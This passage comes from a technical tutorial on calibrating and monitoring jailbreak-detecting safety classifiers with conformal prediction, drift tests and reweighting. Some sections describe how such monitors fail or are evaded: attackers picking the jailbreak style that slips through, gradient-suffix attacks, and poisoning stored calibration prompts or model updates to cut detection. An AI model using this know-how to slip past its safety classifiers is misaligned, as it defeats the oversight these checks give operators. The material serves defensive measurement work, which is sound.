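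$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002 \times 0.998}{390}} \approx 0.23 \text{ percentage points}$$

The final rate of 5.5% is about 23 of these standard deviations above 0.2%. At that rate, the detector would miss about 21 attacks in a month instead of the expected one or none. Even a 99% interval based on the early months would have been useless by the end of the year.

The figure of 23 overstates the evidence, because the attacks are not independent. About 3,000 of them come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. One template that evades the detector can therefore cause many misses in the same month. The timing is partly simulated, since votes are only a proxy for use. But the detector's confidence on the hardest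 jailbreaks also declined steadily over the year, which suggests real drift and not just the effect of one template.

Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels did no better. This self-training worked because the prompts drifted so little from one week to the next that the detector's own labels were nearly always right.

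When the initial training data covered one week instead of a month and retraining was monthly, self-training barely improved detection. It caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% caught by the unchanged detector.

Self-training also failed on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that drew harmful answers from a language model, the detector caught 10% of AutoDAN attacks and 14% of GCG attacks. A separate method caught 51% and 79%, respectively. It isolates the suspected jailbreak, combines it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a language model answers them. It works better on new attacks because it tests what a prompt does, but it caught fewer of the jailbreaks in the main dataset.

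Self-training would keep the classifier's error rate steadier, making old and new batches more alike. But the developer would have to keep the calibration batches out of every round of retraining, because rerunning the classifier on batches it has trained on gives biased error rates. People would still have to label the calibration batches.

### Updates to the underlying model

Some safety classifiers are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the language model they protect. Updating the language model changes the probe's input even if the probe itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect across 16 updates of public models. Before each update, they set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed.

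In the first set of tests, mostly on updates that turned a base model into one that follows instructions, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second set, mostly on updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and at least halved in one.

Checking the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a standard measure, would not have revealed any of this, because it moved by at most 0.0058 in each of these cases. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it depends only on how prompts are ranked. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold.

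False negative rates also changed. In the case with the largest relative rise in false positives, the probe's false negative rate fell from 60% to 21% because more harmful prompts also crossed the threshold. In the one case where false positives fell, an update to the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model, the false negative rate rose from 26% to 64%. An interval calibrated before that update would not be useful after it, even though the prompts were the same.

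Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a worse failure in a simulation. They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and then altered the embeddings to imitate an update. A change they describe as about 2% of the embedding's length reduced AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so its scores gave little sign of the failure.

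This result is weak evidence about real updates. By the paper's formula, the main test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of about 900 or 1,000 coordinates of an embedding of length 1, so the total disturbance would be about 60% of the embedding's length. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. In the real updates that Shire and Kim studied, the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, and the damage came from the fixed threshold.

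That kind of damage is easier to repair. In the first set of tests, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to 1% in all nine cases. The false negative rate can still differ from its old value after the reset, so the developer has to rerun the updated system on the stored harmful prompts and recalibrate the interval. This takes computing time, but neither step needs new labels.

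### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. If attackers do, old batches can be a poor guide to the next one even when nothing else has changed. Suppose attackers try five role-play styles in private each week and use only the one that gets through most often. If the styles' underlying miss rates vary as much as the weekly rates in the running example, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points around 10%, the chosen style's miss rate will average about 14%. The scaled interval of 3.8% to 16.2% would then cover about 76% of role-play batches, or about 62% if attackers chose from ten styles.

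The batch would still be recorded as role-play, with the usual language and size, so a model based on those features would give the same interval as before. The classifier's mean score might be the only feature to change, and it would fall if the chosen style lowers scores generally. Gradient attacks automate the search and can try far more than ten variants, so coverage against them has no useful lower limit.

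Attackers may also interfere with repairs. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They also simulated an attacker who controls the model update. In one of three targeted harm categories, this attacker reduced detection in three of five attempts without triggering either of two label-free checks. Testing on held-out labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed all three of those attacks.

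The developer can reduce the problem by having testers attack the current classifier before each forecast, with the same time and number of attempts every week. If every calibration batch comes from these attacks, the interval accounts for how attackers select inputs. The guarantee then applies to the testers' next batch, which may be easier for the classifier than a batch from a more determined attacker.

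### Why the size of a shift says little about the damage

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that a single event can affect similar conformal predictors very differently. The study used eight prediction tasks on business orders during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The predictors produced sets of labels rather than intervals, with a target coverage of 90%. Lee calibrated them on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later orders.

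Coverage on the later orders ranged from 12.4% to 99.9% across tasks. It fell by more than 70 percentage points for three tasks and by about 11 or less for four others. When the comparison used only data from 2018 and 2019, the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller, so the pandemic period probably caused most of the decline.

Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the detected shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. The tests compare the inputs before and after the shift, and inputs can change a lot while hardly affecting the predictions.

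How heavily a model relied on one feature mattered more. At least two of the tasks that failed badly depended mainly on a document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the old and the new data. The task with 99.9% coverage also used a feature for the sales organization, and 61% of those values appeared in both. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the share of a model's predictions that came from its top feature had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. This correlation held for one type of decision-tree model and was much weaker for neural networks, so heavy reliance on one feature is a warning sign but does not predict coverage loss for every type of model.

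A developer who predicts miss rates from template identifiers would run a similar risk, because the model will not have seen most of next month's templates. The running example's predictor relies entirely on attack family, which is safe only while new batches come from the two families in the record and each family's average miss rate stays about the same.

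## Detecting a shift before the labels arrive

People may take days or weeks to label a batch, but the classifier scores every prompt as soon as it arrives. A classifier built on a language model also computes an embedding of each prompt. Tests on the scores or embeddings can therefore detect a change long before the labels arrive. But they can show only that the inputs have changed, not whether the false negative rate has, because that rate also depends on which prompts are harmful.

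### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference scores that are at most $s$, and $F_w(s)$ the same share among the latest $w$ scores. The statistic is

$$D_w = \sup_s \left|F_w(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|$$

Suppose 95 of 100 reference scores are at most 0.5, but only 70 of the latest 100 are. These fractions differ by 0.25, so $D_w$ is at least 0.25. For a single comparison of two independent samples of 100, a threshold of about 0.19 keeps the chance of a false alarm near 5%.

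A monitor repeats the comparison after every prompt as its window slides forward, so it has many chances to exceed the threshold by luck. To allow for this, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest $D_w$ in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for a related kind of test, and its rank argument also applies here. The rule picks the threshold from the ranked maxima just as split conformal prediction picks a half-width from the ranked residuals. For a false-alarm probability of 3% and 50 streams, the threshold is the largest of the 50 maxima. Leong's threshold is lower, between the 48th and 49th smallest, which implies a false-alarm probability of 4% to 6%.

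This guarantee requires the monitored stream to be exchangeable with the 50 streams when no shift has occurred. It also holds only for streams of the same length, since a monitor that runs longer has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A conformal p-value ranks one new score against $n$ reference scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

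If 4 of 500 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/501, or about 1%. When the new score is exchangeable with the reference scores, the chance of a p-value this small is at most 1%. To detect changes in either direction, a monitor can compute a p-value for each direction and double the smaller one.

One such p-value is weak evidence, because about 1 in 100 ordinary prompts will produce one. A test martingale combines many of them in the way a gambler's capital combines bets. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by a betting function that averages 1 when p-values are uniform. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, used

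$$f_\epsilon(p) = 1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

With $\epsilon=-1$, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the capital by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the capital has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$, by Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

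The p-values are independent and uniform if the observations are exchangeable, each new score is ranked against all earlier ones, and ties are broken at random. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that p-values computed from one frozen reference set are positively dependent. If the 500 reference scores include unusually few high ones, ordinary high scores will keep getting p-values that are too small, and over a long stream this error can lead a flexible betting rule to raise a false alarm. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) adjusts the p-values to allow for an unlucky reference set, which reduces power somewhat.

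Leong's martingale monitor used a frozen set of 500 harmless scores. Its betting function, $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, multiplies the capital by about 7.5 when $p$ is 0.01 and roughly halves it when $p$ is 0.5. The monitor started a new martingale at every step, kept the latest 50, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 1,000, which takes four p-values of 0.01 in a row. False alarms occurred in at most 1% of 200 unshifted streams per classifier, a rate Leong presents as a measurement, not a proven bound. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores, so the test could not reveal the problem with a frozen reference.

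A growing reference avoids the dependence, but shifted scores gradually join the reference, so the evidence builds more slowly and may stop building. Capital also shrinks while there is no shift. A gambler who always bets with $\epsilon=-1$ typically loses about 4% of their capital per step, so only about 1% is left after 100 steps without a shift, and a later shift takes longer to detect.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure solves this second problem by taking the factor by which the capital has grown since each earlier step and adding these factors up. With a threshold of $c$, the average time to the first false alarm is at least $c$ steps. For example, with one batch a week and a threshold of 100, the average is at least 100 weeks. Over a long enough run, there will still probably be a false alarm.

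These guarantees also assume that the developer uses only the p-values to decide when to stop. According to *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), the guarantees can fail in theory if the decision depends on anything else in the data, such as the wording of the prompts, although the paper's simulations showed no violation.

### How quickly a monitor reacts

Leong tested the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two small DeBERTa-type models, one of which, Text-Moderation, had started as a general content-moderation model. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five shifted sets: paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages placed in long texts, public jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes from gradient attacks. Running every combination of classifier and shifted set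 with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores gave 800 runs, or "cells".

A run counted as a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and a paired stream without a change produced no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the paired stream. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, at which point shifted prompts made up about 40% of the window.

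| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Gradient suffixes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The table gives delays in prompts, averaged over both window sizes. Paraphrases took two to three times as long to detect with the two large classifiers as with the small ones, so a delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another. The false-alarm rates average 5.6%, in line with the 4% to 6% that the rank argument implies, but they are not an independent check, because every paired stream contained the same 500 prompts, which also made up one of the streams used to set the threshold.

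The experiment does not measure how well the monitor detects lost accuracy. The streams change from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so even a perfect classifier's scores would jump from low to high and set off the alarm. The developer in the running example needs to detect a change from familiar jailbreaks to ones that the classifier misses more often. Since both kinds are harmful, the scores would probably move much less, and the experiment does not measure how long detection would take in that case.

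Varied harmless prompts can also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mix that included general chat, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer should therefore set the threshold on traffic similar to what the monitor will receive, and reset it when the harmless traffic changes.

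### Testing whole batches

A developer can also use a two-sample test to compare a complete batch with a reference set, instead of following a stream. The test can use representations as well as scores. Leong tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar representations are within each set and between the two. It detected all 120 shifted streams at the first full window, with false alarms on 0% to 10% of 30 unshifted windows per classifier. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a two-sample test to a language model's internal states. The test needs only a reference set without attacks, and on one jailbreak dataset it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

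Analysts often set the threshold for such tests by shuffling the two sets together many times and recomputing the statistic. This is valid if single prompts are exchangeable between the sets, but in the running example they are not. Suppose the share of role-play scores below some value varies from week to week as much as the miss rate does, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, of which chance in drawing the 400 prompts would produce only 1.5 on its own. A test that allows only for that chance would then raise an alarm in about 44% of ordinary weeks, instead of the nominal 5%.

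Ranking batches against batches is safer. The developer can compute $D$ between each of the 50 role-play calibration batches and a fixed set of older scores, do the same for the new batch, and turn the new batch's rank into a p-value. Like the interval, this only requires the batches to be exchangeable. The smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a single week cannot give strong evidence. But if each week's batch is added to the reference batches, two record distances in a row would raise a martingale with Leong's betting function from 1 to about 22. If the alarm is set to go off when the martingale reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%.

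### Checking prompts against every known source

A monitor that pools all attack prompts would also react when attackers switch from role-play to encoding, even though the developer has past batches of both. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, a detector designed to ignore such switches. Persist-3 tests whether at least one known source (an attack method used on a particular language model) could have produced the recent prompts.

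1. For each known source $k$, measure how far the new prompt's representation is from that source's typical prompts, and rank this distance against held-out prompts from the source to get a p-value $p_k$.
2. Average $-\log p_k$ over the last 10 prompts.
3. Take the smallest of these averages over all known sources.
4. Raise an alarm if this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

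$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(X_r)$$

For prompts that come from source $k$, the average of $-\log p_k$ is about 1. An alarm is raised when the smallest of these averages across the sources exceeds a threshold, which was 2.39 in one version of the experiment. If the average is 3.5 for role-play and 1.1 for encoded prompts, there is no alarm, because the prompts look like ordinary encoded ones. If the averages are 3.5 and 2.8, the prompts fit neither source, and the minimum of 2.8 raises an alarm.

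Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at a single moment in the stream. The limit holds when prompts are independent draws from one known source and the detector and threshold are fixed in advance. It is loose, at roughly 13% with 100 held-out prompts per source and a threshold of 2.39. In practice, they chose the threshold on validation streams, allowing alarms on at most 1% of streams from a single known source and 5% of streams that switched between known sources.

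The tests covered eleven attack methods and four language models, treating one source at a time as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown source halfway, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches and a cumulative detector detected 64.8%. The cumulative detector adds the largest adjusted source p-value at each step to a Shiryaev-Roberts sum. Neither detector raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source.

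The cumulative detector does better because weak evidence can add up over hundreds of prompts. Limiting its memory to 10 prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%. But its total still includes evidence from before a switch, whereas Persist-3's result depends only on the last 12 prompts and so reflects the current source. The cumulative detector seems the better choice for deciding when to pay for labels. Persist-3 is more useful if attackers change methods often and the developer wants to know whether the latest prompts are still of a known kind.

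Persist-3 detected a new source more often the farther it was from its nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. If a new source gives the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those p-values can tell them apart. The streams contained only attack prompts. That suits batches written by testers, but a developer monitoring user traffic would first have to separate the attacks from other prompts.

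### When scores and errors disagree

Scores can change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose 80% of role-play prompts but only 30% of encoded ones score above 0.9. If the share of encoded batches rises from half to three quarters, and each batch counts equally, the pooled share of prompts above 0.9 falls from 55% to 42.5%. A monitor of the pooled scores would probably raise an alarm, although the classifier does no worse on either family and the scaled intervals still cover about 90% of batches. Monitoring each family separately avoids this false alarm.

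In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect on medical spending data. After they changed the mix of people, the coverage of a 90% interval went up, yet a standard martingale raised an alarm. They recommend running one monitor on the inputs and another on the prediction errors. If only the error monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. But the error monitor needs labels, so in the running example it can only confirm a problem once the labels arrive.

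*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of the size of the shift. It raises few alarms for harmless shifts under certain assumptions about how the data change. But similar assumptions are often hard to check, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

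Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same shift as a real change in the population. Leong's experiment had such a fault. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still detected a shift, but the signal from those 200 prompts came from the harmless text around the passage.

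Errors can also rise while the scores look normal, and no test on the scores alone will detect that. The developer therefore needs to label a random sample of prompts regularly, even in weeks without an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

After ruling out a software fault, the developer should have people label a fresh random sample from the affected family. Until the results are in, the developer should mark the old interval as provisional and widen it, or withdraw it if the prompts seem to belong to a new family. Without labels, the developer can't know how much to widen it. For example, if the average role-play miss rate had risen from 10% to 18%, an interval still centred on 10% would need a half-width of about 12.9 points instead of 6.2 to cover 90% of batches.

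An automated judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an error rate. Zhang and colleagues use the judge's labels on many prompts and correct them with human labels on a few. Suppose the judge's labels give the classifier an overall error rate of 14% on 1,000 prompts. On another 100 prompts, human labels give 12% and the judge's labels give 9%. The corrected estimate is 14 + (12 − 9) = 17%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided both sets are random samples of the same traffic.

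The monitor raises an alarm when the average error rate since the start is clearly above its old level plus a tolerance. This average reacts slowly to a late change. After 20 weeks at 10% and four at 18%, it is only 11.3%. A developer who uses the method to follow up an alarm should therefore start a new average at the alarm. Labelling more than one batch is also worthwhile, because role-play rates vary by several points from week to week and a single bad result may not last.

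If the labelled error rates match the old predictions, the developer can restore the interval and add the new prompts to the monitor's reference, so the same harmless change doesn't keep setting off alarms. Updating the reference without labels would be risky, because it could add harmful drift to the reference and stop that drift from setting off alarms. If the error rates have changed, the developer has to refit the predictor and recalibrate it on batches collected after the change. At one batch a week, collecting the minimum of nine calibration batches takes nine weeks, unless testers produce batches of the new kind faster.

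## Reweighting past batches toward the new mix

Weighted conformal prediction corrects an interval when attackers keep using the same kinds of attack but in different proportions. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed weighting each calibration residual by its density ratio, which is how much more likely that kind of batch is in the new data than in the calibration data. An attack family that becomes more common then has more influence on the interval's width. The method needs no labels from the new batches.

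### The weighted quantile

Suppose that 80 of the developer's 100 calibration batches are role-play and the other 20 are multilingual, with harmful requests in languages other than English. Next month's tests will be 40% role-play and 60% multilingual. The weights are

$$w_{\text{role-play}} = \frac{0.40}{0.80} = 0.5, \qquad w_{\text{multilingual}} = \frac{0.60}{0.20} = 3$$

and over the 100 calibration batches they add up to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100. The new batch gets the weight of its own family. Since nobody knows its residual yet, the method places that weight at infinity. For a new multilingual batch, 3/103 of the total weight, or 2.9%, is at infinity. For a new role-play batch it is 0.5/100.5, or 0.5%. The half-width is the weighted quantile

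$$\text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{W}\,\delta_{R_i} + \frac{w_{n+1}}{W}\,\delta_\infty\right), \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w_j$$

where $R_i$ is the residual of calibration batch $i$. Suppose these are the five largest residuals:

| Residual | Family | Weight | Total weight of larger residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | Multilingual | 3 | 0 |
| 14 points | Multilingual | 3 | 3 |
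| 12 points | Role-play | 0.5 | 6 |
| 11 points | Multilingual | 3 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 points | Role-play | 0.5 | 9.5 |

At 90% coverage, a tenth of the total weight may lie above the half-width. For a new multilingual batch, that is 10.3. The new batch accounts for 3 of this, leaving 7.3 for the calibration batches. The half-width is therefore 11 points, the smallest residual with no more than 7.3 of calibration weight above it. For a new role-play batch, the calibration batches are left with 9.55, so the half-width is 9.5 points. Without weights, both half-widths would be the tenth largest residual.

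### Why it covers, and what it assumes

If the 101 batches are exchangeable and their dates are removed, each has a 1 in 101 chance of being the new one. After a change in the mix, each batch's chance is proportional to its density ratio, so a given multilingual batch is six times as likely to be the new one as a given role-play batch. The new residual is therefore a weighted random draw from the 101 residuals, and it is at or below their weighted 90% quantile at least 90% of the time. As in the unweighted proof, setting the unknown residual to infinity does not change whether the interval covers it.

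Tibshirani and colleagues could not give a useful upper limit on coverage without further conditions, because one batch can carry a large share of the weight. With equal weights, each batch carries 1/101 of the weight.

This argument requires the calibration batches to be independent draws from the old mix and the new batch to be an independent draw from the new mix. It also requires pure covariate shift, meaning that error rates within each family stay the same while the mix of families changes. Weighting by family therefore cannot help when a new style of role-play prompt is harder to detect. Weighting by age may help, because recent batches are more likely to contain the new style.

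The density ratios must be known up to a constant factor, which cancels. Every kind of batch in the new mix must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and even a few examples may not be enough. If only 5 of the 100 calibration batches were multilingual, each would have a weight of 12, and a new multilingual batch would put 12/112, or 10.7%, of the weight at infinity, so its 90% interval would run from 0% to 100%. With six multilingual batches, the share at infinity is 9.1% and the interval is finite.

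### Adding weights to scaled residuals

The proof works for any score that the developer computes the same way for every batch, so it applies unchanged to scaled residuals. The developer takes the weighted quantile of the scaled residuals, again called $d$, and multiplies it by the new batch's spread estimate.

Suppose that prediction errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points for role-play batches and 6.7 for multilingual ones. Without weighting, a constant half-width would be about 7.3 points, and the interval would cover only 81% of batches in the new mix. Weighting widens the half-width to about 9.5 points and restores 90% coverage overall, but coverage remains uneven between families, at 99% for role-play batches and 84% for multilingual ones.

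Scaling with an accurate spread estimate gives 90% coverage in both families, whatever the mix, so weights would only add noise. Weights are more useful when the spread estimate is wrong. If the estimate for multilingual batches were 20% too low, unweighted scaled intervals would cover about 87% of the new mix. Weighting would raise $d$ by about a tenth and bring coverage back to 90%.

### How many batches the weights leave

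Unequal weights make the record less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.5^2 + 20 \times 3^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{200} = 50$$

The developer's 100 batches therefore carry about as much information about the new mix as 50 equally weighted ones. In the running example, where encoded batches go from half of the total to three quarters, encoded batches would get a weight of 1.5 and the rest 0.5, and the effective sample size would be 80.

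Tibshirani and colleagues tested this measure on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They used a quarter of the data for calibration and resampled the test data to favour certain values of two features. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted data, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more across random splits for weighted intervals than for ordinary intervals on unshifted data. Ordinary intervals varied as much as weighted ones when they used only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration points, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

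For a developer with a single calibration set, the effective number of batches may be lower still. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) divides the number of calibration points by the average density ratio among the 10% of new cases (for a 90% target) where the ratio is largest. In the example, that average is 3, which gives 33 batches instead of 50. The lower figure is the relevant one if the largest residuals come mostly from multilingual batches, because a few heavily weighted batches then determine the half-width. Some earlier bounds divide by the largest density ratio instead, which can be much more pessimistic. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%, so its density ratio is 21, but the average over the top 5% of new cases is only 5.2.

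Pournaderi also shows how much to raise the target so that a given calibration set is very likely to reach the original target. This takes far more data than the developer has. With density ratios of up to 4, a 95% target and 95% confidence, one of the simpler bounds needs at least 1,100 calibration points to give a useful interval.

Limiting the largest weights raises the effective sample size but introduces bias. Capping the multilingual weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size from 50 to 64. But the two families would then have equal total weight, so the interval would be calibrated for an even mix. Under the normal distributions above, it would cover about 88% of next month's batches.

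### Where the density ratios come from

When only the shares of a few families change, the ratios are easy to estimate. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give each family a total weight equal to its future share $q_k$ and divide it equally among the family's $n_k$ calibration batches, with nothing at infinity. If every family has at least one calibration batch, coverage is at least

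$$1 - \alpha - \max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k}$$

In the example, the largest term is 0.6/20, or 3 percentage points, so coverage is at least 87%. The developer needs to know only how many batches each family has in the record, not how likely each family was to enter it. If the future shares are also unknown, the developer can estimate them from $m$ new batches, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most a further $1/(m+1)$. The estimate requires each new batch's family but not its error rate.

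A wrong guess about the future mix can reduce coverage more. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote a general bound from earlier work, which limits the loss of coverage to half the average absolute error in the weights. If multilingual batches turned out to be 70% of the new mix instead of 60%, the bound would allow coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. The actual loss is often much smaller. Under the normal distributions above, the weighted constant-width interval would still have about 89% coverage.

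The developer in the example should probably calibrate each family separately instead of using weights, because twenty multilingual batches are enough to do so and separate calibration protects coverage under any mix. Weighting is more useful when there are many small families. With 20 families of five batches each, no family has the nine batches required for its own 90% interval. A weighted interval for the whole mix would lose at most 2 points of coverage as long as no family's future share exceeded 10%.

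A developer may also want weights that reflect the wording of prompts, which requires a model of the density ratio. The usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it gives an item a probability $p$ of being new, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat w = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

With equal numbers of old and new items, a 0.75 probability that an item is new gives it a ratio of 3. Estimating ratios this way worked well on the aerofoil data, which had only five features. Ratios from logistic regression and from a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage. But the forest sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

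Ratios are much harder to estimate for text embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in practice has limited the use of conformal methods under distribution shift.

### When the ratio model separates old from new perfectly

Leong tried this approach with four safety classifiers and three of the shifted prompt sets from the monitoring experiment. The experiment concerned prediction sets for the labels of single prompts, not intervals for the error rates of batches, and the target coverage was 90%. For each combination, Leong used 300 calibration prompts and 200 shifted ones, fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. These are the results for paraphrased harmful prompts:

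| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

Weighting helped DeBERTa a lot but barely helped the other three. The embeddings of those three have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and when there are more dimensions than prompts, a linear rule can almost always separate any two sets perfectly. The regression therefore gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, and every weight was set to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights cancel, so the result was ordinary conformal prediction with almost no adjustment.

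The effective sample size does not reveal this failure. It was 300, the maximum, because all the weights were equal. A low value means that the interval depends on a few batches. But if other evidence points to a large shift, a value near the maximum means that the weights are not correcting for it. A developer should therefore also check how many weights are at the floor and whether the ratio model can distinguish old from new among held-out items.

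As a control, Leong split unshifted prompts at random into "old" and "new". On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the ratio model overfit random differences between the two groups, classifying 94% of its training items correctly but doing no better than chance on held-out ones. Although there was no shift to correct, 30% of the weights fell to the floor and the effective sample size dropped to 147.

Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, which made the failure harder to notice. Tibshirani and colleagues instead give each new case its own density ratio. If the ratio model separates the two sets perfectly, a new prompt's own ratio is at the upper limit of 10. With 300 calibration prompts at 0.1 each, using that ratio would put a quarter of the total weight at infinity, and every prediction set would contain both labels. Such sets are useless, but the developer would have learned from them that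 the calibration data contained nothing comparable.

The fixed weight also produced some of the apparent improvement. A weight of 1 counts as much as ten calibration prompts at the minimum weight, which moves the cutoff from the 90.3% quantile of the calibration scores to the 93.0% quantile. The higher cutoff alone can raise coverage a little.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before fitting the ratio model made the weights differ again. Leong measured the effect on coverage only for the public jailbreaks, which the paper calls temporal shift although the prompts are not ordered by date. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's 69.0% appears to be its coverage without weights. Weighting with the full embeddings had already given 76.5%, so compression probably added about 13 points. The effective sample size fell to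 about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128.

A more basic problem with all these coverage figures is that the experiment changed the labels along with the wording, since every calibration prompt was harmless and every shifted prompt was harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat covariate shift and label shift as separate cases that need different weights. Neither set of weights can help here, because the calibration data contain no harmful prompts to upweight. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how often a classifier misses harmful ones, so the gains in coverage are not evidence that weighting corrects for new jailbreaks. The finding that the ratio model separates old from new too easily still stands, because it does not depend on the labels.

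### Keeping the ratio model simple

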